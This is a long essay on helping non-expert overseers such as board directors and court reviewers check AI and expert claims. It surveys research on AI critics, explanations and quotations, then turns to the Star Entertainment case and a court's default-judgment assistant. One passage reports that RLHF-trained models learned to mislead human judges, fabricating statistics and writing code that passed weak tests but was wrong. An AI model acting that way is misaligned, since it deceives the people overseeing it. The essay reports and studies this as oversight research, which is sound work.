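Zhang and colleagues choose checks at random so that the AI cannot steer the overseer away from an error. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two places at once, and picks one at random each time. If the schedule violates only one of 100 requirements, each draw has a 1% chance of picking it. If she carries out 90% of her checks correctly, she needs 332 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule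 down to 5%, so she would do better to go through all 100 requirements once.

No one has yet tested the method on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one AI model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer. These simulations omitted the checks that the mathematics requires. The table shows how often the questioning model accepted the original answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and *Humanity's Last Exam* is harder.

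| Model answering, model checking | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | *Humanity's Last Exam* | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Humanity's Last Exam* | 73% | 37% |

On the science questions, both checkers accepted far more right answers than wrong ones. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a related paper, attributes this kind of failure to a checker that knows too little about the subject to challenge the answer. A director who questions an AI about banking software could easily have the same problem, and she would not learn this from a long, polite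 exchange.

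## AI critics and explanations given to human checkers

A critic is an AI assistant that points out possible flaws in an answer and leaves the decision to the human checker. For example, a director who knows little about banking software may not know which part of an AI's answer to question, and a critic could narrow the search. Much of the research on critics is about helping the people whose ratings are used to train AI models. Researchers call this rater assistance.

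### Finding more flaws and inventing some

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. The researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. For some summaries, the researchers had the writer hide a subtle flaw.

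People working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and people who saw the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time. The writers of the misleading summaries judged that 73% of the objections raised without the model's help were valid, compared with 71% of those raised with it. But people with help raised more objections, so they also raised more invalid ones. By a rough calculation from the published averages, invalid objections rose from 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and valid ones from 0.62 to 0.96.

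People with help also rated model-written summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 from people working alone. The summaries may have deserved some of that drop, but a list of flaws can also make people distrust good work. The objections alone can't show how much each effect contributed, because nobody had to accept or reject a summary.

The models also seemed to detect some bad summaries without naming the flaw. The absence of criticism is therefore only weak evidence that a report is sound, and a director could separately ask the critic how likely the report is to contain a serious error.

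*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT. Because the programmers knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found one or merely sounded expert.

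CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. However, it also invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the critiques. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of *r* + *λn*, where *r* is a predicted quality score, *n* is the number of passages criticised and *λ* (lambda) is a setting. Suppose a short critique has a quality score of 2.0 and criticises two passages, while a long one has a score of 1.4 and criticises five. If *λ* is 0.1, the short critique is chosen because its total is 2.2 and the long one's is 1.9. If *λ* is 0.3, the long one is chosen, with a total of 2.9 against 2.6. Longer critiques caught more real bugs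 but also contained more false ones, and the researchers did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

When reviewers could edit CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by removing bad comments. But they were programmers who could run the code, and a nonexpert overseer, such as a director, would have more trouble deciding what to delete.

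CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it objected to one, another person reviewed the answer and the objection, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When people reviewed answers rated flawless again without a critique, they lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The first group included only answers CriticGPT had objected to, so this difference doesn't show how much its critiques helped reviewers.

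False alarms are a bigger problem when the expert is usually right. If a critic objects to 80% of misleading reports and 20% of sound ones, and 90 of 100 reports are sound, it will raise 8 justified alarms and 18 false ones. A director who investigates all 26 will catch most of the misleading reports, but one who tires of false alarms may stop reading the critic's objections. AISI raises a related concern that people who audit AI systems may struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they check is fine.

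### Explanations compared with evidence

Many assistants give a verdict and explain it instead of listing possible flaws. This saves the overseer work, but it gives her a conclusion she can accept without checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on 80 people, who each judged 20 claims designed to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, the passages together with the verdict and explanation, or separate ChatGPT explanations of why the claim was true and why it was false.

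ChatGPT's own verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

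Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, but the two kinds of help had different effects when ChatGPT's verdict was right than when it was wrong. People who read explanations took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for passages, but they accepted about two thirds of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have been right 78% of the time.

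In Si's experiment, showing people ChatGPT's explanations for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but people then did worse when ChatGPT's original verdict was right. Recchia and colleagues had found no such decline with two-sided arguments, though their participants could question the model afterwards. Si's participants often had to choose between two plausible paragraphs. For example, ChatGPT's explanation supporting the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers by number of wins confirmed that ranking, and a reader without the passages could not tell that he ranked fifth.

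Showing people the explanation along with the passages did not clearly help more than showing them the passages alone, though with only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who had both did worse than people who had only the passages. This difference may be due to chance, but the results give no reason to think that a sound source offsets a wrong explanation.

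### Why a fluent assistant can be harder to check

People who overruled a wrong explanation in Si's experiment most often did so because it contradicted itself. A model that writes better contradicts itself less often. Suppose every right answer is consistent and half of the wrong ones are. Finding an answer consistent then doubles the odds that it is right. If the model learns to make all its wrong answers consistent too, finding an answer consistent no longer changes those odds.

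*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary training could teach models to mislead people without anyone intending it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They rewarded answers based on predicted human ratings, and programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

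They then hired 35 people to judge answers about the texts and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The first group could read the text and had three minutes for each answer. The students could run the programs and had ten minutes for each one. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers before and after the training.

| Task and reward | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
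| Text questions, ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Text questions, general user preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their fabricated evidence more convincing and their arguments for wrong answers more consistent. One model made up statistics, and the person judging the answer cited them as a reason to agree. The models' programs also became harder to read, so the students checking them relied on their own tests, which many wrong programs passed. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead, their wrong answers misled people much less. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and people had little time. The size of the effect therefore may not carry over to a current assistant, though the incentive still applies wherever developers reward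 approval.

A more fluent assistant is often more accurate, so an overseer may do better with it even if she catches fewer of its errors. But she can't judge its accuracy by its manner. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, though later corrections reversed the effect. People rated the model promoting the theory as more informative and collaborative, so a board that chooses an assistant by asking directors which one they found most helpful could choose badly.

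### Quotations without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested nine kinds of assistance in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People recruited online judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output.

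The first step was to find where people were needed. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Using people's votes for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

On the 280 difficult sentences, the only assistance that clearly helped was search results and quotations shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict. It raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and made little difference when the verdict was wrong (64%, compared with 62% without help). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the verdict was right, but clearly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong, despite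 several warnings that the assistant could mislead them.

One likely reason is that an AI can find the right document but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person who sees only the quotation may draw a better one. Showing checkers two full analyses with opposite verdicts, like a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

When people used the quotations for the difficult sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, or about 167 errors in 1,918 sentences, compared with 236 for the AI alone. Practice may explain part of the gain, because these people worked later than the unassisted group and some had taken part before. In a final round, individual unassisted people were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full analysis made people less accurate. A company that gives its directors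 an assistant should therefore test it again after they have used it for a while.

Quotations help only if people read them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each considered eight claims, such as one that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, they saw an AI verdict and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

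The researchers made half of the AI's verdicts wrong and let people either use a verdict or ask for more research. People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But at those rates, if the AI were right three times out of four and unnecessary research counted as a mistake, people would make fewer good decisions than if they used every verdict. Unnecessary research may be a minor mistake for a board, which can often wait a week for another document.

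Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether the explanation supported the verdict or gave reasons for the AI's uncertainty. However, only about 56% of people who received an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Everyone could see the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped. Warren and colleagues also left out the documents' sources, and some people treated statistics as a sign of a reliable source. An invented statistic could mislead people who do this, as one did in Wen's experiment.

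### Knowing when to ask a person

Jain's approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested it on a wider set of tasks with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The questions covered science, facts, long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time. Handing some questions to people raised this to only 69.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

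People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A board worried about a misleading expert therefore can't assume that its AI assistant will report low confidence when the expert has fooled the assistant.

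The researchers then showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the 122 questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5 points on the others, and that smaller gain was statistically uncertain. People also tended to favour the first answer, even when the second was right.

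Another method split each question into about nine smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about stories and fell by 42 on difficult science questions, but neither figure is precise because each source supplied only about 15 questions on average. The method made no difference on deception because the smaller questions didn't address it. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI divided the gardening advice into parts and included no question about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

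An assistant that checks a board paper sentence by sentence could make the same mistake. It might confirm that a supplier wrote a letter, that the letter expressed confidence and that testing had taken place, without checking whether the tests were finished. The director should give it that question herself before it divides up the paper.

### Critiques of research and expert ratings

Even specialists who review scientific work can't repeat every experiment they read about. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) tested AI critiques of plans for behavioural experiments. One version of the critic first ran each planned experiment on simulated participants. Raters judged its critiques more important and valid than human ones (p = 0.013), but a version without the simulation did no better than people. The raters were four of the study's own authors, so an outside panel should repeat the comparison. If the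 result holds, a critic may gain more from trying out a plan than from only reading it, as with computer code.

Some AI critiques are not worth a reviewer's time. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) collects critiques of positions on abstract questions, and the model-written ones were disproportionately weak. The raters did not see who had written each critique, but they could often guess, which may have affected their ratings. Abstract arguments may also be harder to critique because the critic has no experiment or program to run.

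Even a good critique can reduce the variety of opinions in a group. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original four reviewers gave the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. Because the trial covered only one paper, it can't show whether the critique drew people towards its own view or helped them agree on the correct one.

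AISI lists as an open question whether raters tend to ignore assistance or follow it slavishly. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a way to test for both. Twelve experts rated teaching videos alone, then again with an AI's scores. The researchers had replaced 26 of those scores with errors that the experts could detect from the video. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them about the planted errors. An expert who followed the assistant slavishly would accept most of the errors, while one who ignored it would gain nothing from its correct scores. A board could plant errors in an assistant's comments on an old report in the same way.

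### Marking rhetoric and tracing sources

Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* (2026) proposes two tools that would direct a reader's attention without deciding for her. Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent a work they cite. Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from and how well supported it is. At TSB, tracing could have led a director from the officer's assurance to the supplier's letter, and then to the caveats in the other suppliers' confirmations, if the assistant had access to them.

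Forethought offers tracing and highlighting as sketches for others to build and reports no tests of either. Jain's results give some reason to expect tracing would help, because it shows the reader the original words. Highlighting is closer to a verdict, and a reader may distrust a marked sentence without learning why the tool marked it.

Developers of a highlighting tool would also need a way to decide which sentences mislead. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought warns that training such tools on what people find helpful could reward persuasiveness instead of truth, as happened with Wen's models. It also warns that a mediocre tool could win people's trust early and be hard to replace, and recommends making tools open to outside audit. A test of highlighting should include sound reports in forceful language and misleading ones in calm language, because a tool that reacted only to tone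 would mark the wrong reports.

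## The Star Entertainment board and directors' use of AI

A tool that flags misleading sentences cannot flag material that someone deleted before the board received the paper. In August 2019, the directors of Star Entertainment, an Australian casino company, received a paper from which Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, had removed material about the company's largest gambling partner. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, later sued eleven of Star's directors and executives over their handling of money-laundering risks and the company's dealings with its bank.

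The findings in *ASIC v Bekier* set out in unusual detail what the executives knew and what they told the board. Justice Michael Lee, who decided the case, also commented on directors who use AI to read their board papers, although AI played no part in the events.

### What the executives knew

Much of Star's high-stakes business came through junkets, which bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and manage their credit. The largest was Suncity, run by Alvin Chau. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Star's turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019. Suncity had its own room, Salon 95, at the Sydney casino.

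In May 2018, a Star investigator reported to Martin that a man in Salon 95 had received A$45,000 in a plastic bag for a "personal business matter". The man was not one of the junket's gamblers, and Suncity's staff would not explain the payment. *The case against Star's chief legal officer* (Neilson, 2026) recounts that a Star lawyer also warned the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, by email that such transactions were of "grave concern". The accounting firm KPMG reported the same month that Star had no formal risk assessment for junkets and no information about the source of their money.

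By mid-2019, Martin had a report from the Hong Kong Jockey Club stating that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises". *The Star decision* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that both executives also knew that Suncity had broken rules overseas and that the Australian Federal Police were interested in it.

The other problem concerned Star's main bank, National Australia Bank. Gamblers were withdrawing money at the bank's machines in the casino with China UnionPay cards, although UnionPay prohibited using its cards to gamble. ASIC put the total at more than A$900 million between 2013 and 2019. When the bank asked what the customers were buying, Star replied in November 2019 that they were spending the money on accommodation and entertainment.

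Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, called that email "badly misleading". Before Star sent it, the chief financial officer had asked for "gaming facilities" to be changed to "world-class entertainment facilities" in an accompanying document. Martin had reviewed the draft and replied that it "looks ok". In March 2020, Bekier received a warning letter containing the claim that the transactions had nothing to do with gambling. He accepted in court that he had known this was false, but he never asked to see what Star had told the bank.

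### What reached the board

The non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not work in management, learned much less. In November 2017 and February 2018, they approved more credit for two junket operators, first a Mr Qin and then Chau. They did this by circular resolution, agreeing in writing without a meeting.

One director then asked for a paper about Qin, which arrived in December 2017 in a 235-page board pack. An appendix contained a report from World-Check, a database for screening people for links to crime. The report recorded that Qin had reportedly been detained in China in 2012 for alleged involvement in money laundering. The paper itself did not direct readers to the entry.

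The board received only summaries of KPMG's reports, which omitted key findings and stated that management had agreed on a response to each recommendation. For the meeting on 26 July 2018, the only written information about Suncity and Salon 95 was a reference in the chief executive's report for May.

In July and August 2019, newspapers named Suncity in allegations that organised crime groups were operating at Crown, a rival casino company. Star's board asked management for more information, which led to the paper that Martin cut. The executives did not tell the board about the false email to the bank.

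The directors also had some reason to feel reassured. In December 2016, an independent report for the casino regulator had found Star's systems adequate, and a 2017 review by AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime agency, was also positive.

### Why the executives lost and the other directors won

Australian law requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in their position. In March 2026, Justice Lee found that Bekier and Martin had breached this duty by not telling the board about serious risks and not dealing properly with the misleading statements to the bank. A few references in appendices were not sufficient disclosure, according to Mondaq's *Star decision*.

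Bekier argued that colleagues had repeatedly assured him that Star's controls worked. Martin argued that Bekier already knew about the risks, and that the board's request had limited what she needed to report. Justice Lee rejected these defences, but he also rejected ASIC's argument that Martin should have told the board to stop dealing with Suncity. Her duty was to give the facts and advice to the directors, who were responsible for the decision.

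The judge dismissed every claim against the seven non-executive directors. They could rely on management's information without checking it unless they knew, or should have known, something that would make a careful director suspicious. He held that what they had seen was not enough to do that. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* points out that ASIC's case was also partly inconsistent, because the more the executives had withheld, the harder it was to blame the non-executive directors for failing to act.

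ASIC argued that the directors would have discovered more if they had asked for background checks. Justice Lee replied that the content of an answer can't show whether a reasonable director would have asked the question. That is a fair way to judge conduct, but anyone deciding whether to use an AI assistant would want to know what its questions might have uncovered.

The directors won the case but did not impress the judge. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* quotes him as writing that the minutes were "not a portrait of directors actively pressing management with difficult questions". He found one notable exception, when a director questioned how Star assessed credit. The non-executive directors may have asked other questions that the minutes left out, but none of them gave evidence in court.

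In June 2026, Lee banned Bekier from managing companies for six years and ordered him to pay A$700,000. He banned Martin for seven years and ordered her to pay A$400,000. Both payments would have been higher if ASIC had not earlier agreed to much lighter penalties for two other executives, who paid A$180,000 and A$60,000. Mallesons reports that Bekier and Martin are appealing, so a higher court could still overturn the findings against them. ASIC has accepted the result for the non-executives.

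### Long board papers and AI summaries

The non-executive directors said they could not reasonably be expected to read such long papers in full, especially when some arrived minutes before a meeting. At two minutes a page, the pack with the entry about Qin would have taken nearly eight hours to read. Justice Lee did not accept the excuse, because a board can control how much it receives and when.

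The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting* also describes his view that managers had a reason to include too much, since a long board pack, while officially meant to inform the board, also protects its writers from criticism. Directors respond by reading what looks central, scanning the rest and assuming that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming.

He discussed this problem and AI around paragraphs 384 to 396 of the March judgment and again at paragraph 1956. He saw nothing "inherently objectionable" in directors getting help from AI, which he thought could ease information overload. But he wanted boards to adopt formal policies, and he warned against "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries. Directors must still read the papers and make their own judgments.

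These remarks did not decide the case, and later courts need not follow them. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as the first in Australia to engage with AI in the boardroom. That is probably why so many law firms have written about the remarks, though they are only a few paragraphs long.

Lee (2026) returned to the subject in a lecture that August, saying that Star's directors "did not suffer from a shortage of information". The papers they received were long, but he had found the two executives in breach largely because those papers omitted important facts. A summary saves time, but an accurate summary of a falsely reassuring paper will also be falsely reassuring.

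### Testing an imaginary assistant on Star's papers

Justice Lee did not consider whether an AI assistant would have helped Star's board, so the analysis here is a thought experiment. The hypothetical assistant can read everything management sent to the directors, but nothing else.

| Subject | What the directors received | What the assistant could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Qin's reported detention | An entry in an appendix | Found it and pointed out that the paper did not discuss it |
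| KPMG's criticism of junket checks | Summaries without key findings | Noticed that the full reports were missing |
| Cash in Salon 95 | A brief reference to concerns | Asked what had happened |
| Suncity's alleged criminal links | A paper with material removed | Noticed how little the paper contained about Suncity, but not what Martin had removed |
| Misleading email to the bank | Nothing | Nothing |

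The entry about Qin would have been the easiest to find. It arrived too late to affect the decision on his credit, but about two months before the directors approved more credit for Chau. An assistant that kept track of earlier packs could have asked whether Star had run the same search on Chau.

KPMG's findings were missing, but the summaries showed that fuller reports existed. Similarly, TSB's directors had their officer's assurance but not the supplier's letter. An assistant can easily list every document that a pack mentions but does not include, even without knowledge of casinos or banking.

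In 2019, directors could also have looked for information outside the board pack. A week before the August board meeting, The Age reported that Star would keep working with Suncity despite its alleged links to organised crime. According to Lee, when the reporter asked Bekier why Star still dealt with the junket, he replied, "Why not?" An assistant that could search the news might have shown directors this article alongside the board paper, although they already knew enough about the allegations to ask for the paper.

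Such an assistant can't reveal a fact that nothing in the papers hints at, and the email to the bank is the clearest example. At best, an assistant could have suggested a routine question about complaints and warnings from outside the company.

Here are some questions that it could have drafted:

- *December 2017:* "An appendix mentions Mr Qin's reported detention in 2012. Who looked into this, and what did they conclude?"
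- *February 2018:* "Has Star run the same search on Mr Chau, and may we see the result before we approve his credit?"
- *May 2018:* "May we have KPMG's full reports, and which of the findings does management dispute?"
- *July 2018:* "What are the concerns about Salon 95, and what have our investigators and lawyers written about them?"
- *August 2019:* "What do we know about Suncity that is not in this paper?"
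- *Every year:* "Has any bank, card company or regulator questioned how our customers pay? May we see the letters and our replies?"

The July question might have mattered most, because Bekier already had the lawyer's email and an honest answer would have revealed the email. But the board could not count on getting one. When it asked about the allegations in 2019, Martin told the board less than she knew and later argued that it had not asked for the rest. A precise written question would have made that argument harder to make. Directors could also have put some of these questions directly to KPMG or the investigator.

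As in the TSB case, good questions are easier to think of in hindsight. A casino's board papers probably mention cash, crime and compliance many times in an ordinary month, and an assistant might have flagged dozens of harmless passages along with the entry about Qin.

A test on Star's old board packs should therefore include packs from casinos that had no comparable trouble. The testers would need to disguise the companies and people, because a current AI model was probably trained on coverage of the Star case and could recognise it.

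An assistant could also change a director's legal position. The non-executive directors won partly because nothing they had seen gave them a duty to investigate. That would have been harder to argue if an assistant had given each of them a note that began with Qin's reported detention. A nervous director might therefore prefer a tool that finds fewer problems, although Justice Lee expected directors to know what was in their board packs anyway.

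### How directors use AI now

Surveys suggest most boards do not yet use AI as a group. AICD cites research by Michael Hartmann in which 86% of Canadian directors said AI was not yet part of their regular strategy discussions. It also cites a 2025 survey of corporate directors, which found that two thirds of boards were not yet using AI in their oversight work.

AICD's *Using AI on board papers* reports that Australian directors use Claude and Microsoft Copilot to sort through board packs, make sense of financial information and draft questions, often before their board has a policy. Justice Lee thought it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors prepare this way. But these sources do not measure how many directors do so, and those who use AI without permission may not admit it in a survey.

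Companies also sell assistants made for boards. Board Intelligence offers one called Lucia, which comments on board papers as people write them and produces summaries. *Board Reporting and AI*, the company's own guide by Priestley, recommends Lucia but warns that AI is unreliable for critical tasks and that people should use it as an editor, not an author. Much of the other advice about these tools comes from law firms, which can charge boards for help with the policies they recommend.

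A few directors have described using AI to challenge a plan. At an AICD event, Tim Trumper said he gave a model news about a takeover and public information about the company, and asked what the investor Warren Buffett and the strategy scholar Michael Porter would want to know. He said the questions "elevated the conversation". Shirley Chowdhary described strategy sessions in which AI used earlier documents to point out gaps in people's thinking.

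Both examples are encouraging, but they concern strategy. A model trained on a lot of business writing can often suggest a sensible question about a takeover. Neither director described using AI for the different task of checking whether a chief executive had left something out of a report.

Before buying an AI assistant, a board could test it by removing an important appendix from some old board packs but not others, and checking which packs it flags as missing a document.

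### What boards gain and what they risk

The best argument for these assistants is that many non-executive directors have little time and don't know the business well enough to think of every good question. Suggested questions give a director something specific to raise with management. Sharry and colleagues suggest that AI could also search a company's records and remind a board that an earlier committee considered a similar deal. If the assistant sends the same questions to everyone, a director may find it less awkward to ask one that implies doubt about a colleague's honesty.

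Confidentiality is the most immediate concern. Board papers often contain legal advice, which a company can usually keep out of court because it is privileged. According to the AICD, law firms warn that a director who pastes a paper into a public AI tool may expose sensitive information and lose that protection. A secure company system reduces the risk, but many directors don't have access to one.

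The assistant may also leave a record that a court can examine. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) recommends that companies decide which document counts as the official minutes and delete the underlying AI material. Sharry and colleagues caution that companies must not delete such material once it could be evidence in a legal dispute. At Star, the minutes were some of the main evidence of what directors had done. An assistant's log would have helped a director if it showed that she had asked about Salon 95, and hurt her if it showed that she had ignored the assistant's suggestion to ask.

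Another difficulty is that when a director uses AI privately, the rest of the board doesn't know what her summary omitted. She may not know either, and in experiments with AI advisers, people often accepted wrong answers they could have caught. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) warns that relying on a summary does not protect a director from liability.

Giving every director the same summary would be more open, but it could make the board less likely to disagree. Board Intelligence's *Section 172 in the age of AI* warns that directors who have all read the same summary may arrive with the same first impression. A board could reduce this risk by using the shared assistant only to find documents and draft questions.

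### Who chooses what the assistant reads

Management may be using AI on the same papers. MinterEllison's *When risk gets lost in the noise* describes management teams starting to use it to draft summaries and pick out the main risks. A director's AI assistant could then be summarising another AI's summary, and could not restore anything that summary left out. Sharry and colleagues recommend that managers disclose whether and how they used AI to prepare a board pack, and that directors disclose whether and how they used it to read the pack.

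Even a perfect summary of the board pack would omit anything management left out of the pack. If executives also decide which files the board's assistant can search, they can keep a document from both the directors and the assistant. They may do this without being dishonest, since a busy manager may think a consultant's full report is too detailed for the board.

The board's audit committee could choose a set of records that the assistant can always search. At Star, these could have included consultants' full reports, investigators' notes, letters to and from the bank, and earlier drafts of board papers. The assistant might then have found KPMG's criticisms, the A$45,000 in the plastic bag and the false email. Even without AI, ordinary word-processing software could have compared Martin's final paper with the earlier draft and shown what she had removed.

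Such wide access would have drawbacks. Executives who know that the board's assistant reads their files may discuss awkward subjects by phone rather than in writing. Directors could also end up trying to run the company, which the law does not expect of non-executives. Privileged advice would need careful protection.

An easier option is for the company secretary, who usually organises the board's papers, to send directors a list of the relevant documents that management left out, with a short reason for each. The assistant could check the list against every report and letter mentioned in the pack. But Star's company secretary was Martin, so a board relying on this list would need someone outside management, such as an auditor, to check it from time to time.

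## AI help for a court and a regulator reviewing filings

A missing document is much easier to notice when the law specifies what the file must contain. California law specifies this for debt buyers, which buy unpaid debts from lenders and then sue the borrowers. Researchers at Stanford University have built an AI tool, the Default Assistant, that helps court staff check whether a debt buyer has filed everything the law requires. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more general assistant, Elsa, for staff who review what companies submit about drugs and medical devices.

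### Debt suits that nobody contests

If a defendant doesn't respond to a suit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt-collection suits at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, according to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Many don't know how to respond, as the Legislative Analyst’s Office's *Default Prove Up Process* (2014) explains, and some have never heard that their lender sold the debt.

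The debt buyer is therefore the expert, with all the records and nobody to contradict it. The overseers are the court's research attorneys and judges, who know the law but have little time. The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, on average. They must check each file, which typically has 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements.

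Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. In 4% of them, the court should have refused judgment because of a major defect, such as the debt buyer suing too late. In 10%, it should have awarded less money, and in 32% it should have sent the papers back for correction. If 4% is typical, the court grants about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse.

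Three trained law students separately checked each case for defects, and their majority view on each requirement served as the correct answer. Their separate answers agreed in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. Some of the majority answers may therefore be wrong, particularly on the date of the last payment, where agreement was lowest.

### How the Default Assistant checks a file

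The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to reduce the review to seven requirements, and then divided each requirement into smaller questions. The assistant works through a file as follows:

1. Software converts the filings, some of which are scanned images, into searchable text and divides it by page.
2. For each small question, the software retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to contain the answer.
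3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the question.
4. The software looks for each of these in the original filing. It discards any that it can't find and replaces the rest with the exact original text.
5. The model uses only this checked evidence to answer "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and citations.
6. If the answer to any small question is "Not Satisfied", the assistant flags the whole requirement for a person to examine.

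In one published example, a debt buyer alleges in its complaint that the debtor last paid on 4 December 2022. The assistant quotes that sentence and links to the page. It must also find evidence of the date in a sworn declaration and check that the debt buyer sued within four years. A reviewer can confirm each point by reading a line or two.

Searching the file for each quotation stops the model from citing a sentence that isn't there. But the software can still miss the right pages, so the assistant could report that evidence is missing when it is on page 48. Such failures were rare in the 20 cases the researchers used to develop the tool.

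### What 66 law students caught and missed

The researchers tested the assistant on 168 other cases. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Both groups used the same checklist and had up to ten minutes per case. The table covers 204 case reviews from each group, with counts reconstructed from the published rates.

| What the papers must show | Defects | Caught alone | Caught with assistant | False alarms alone | False alarms with assistant |
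|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Date of last payment, and a suit within four years | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
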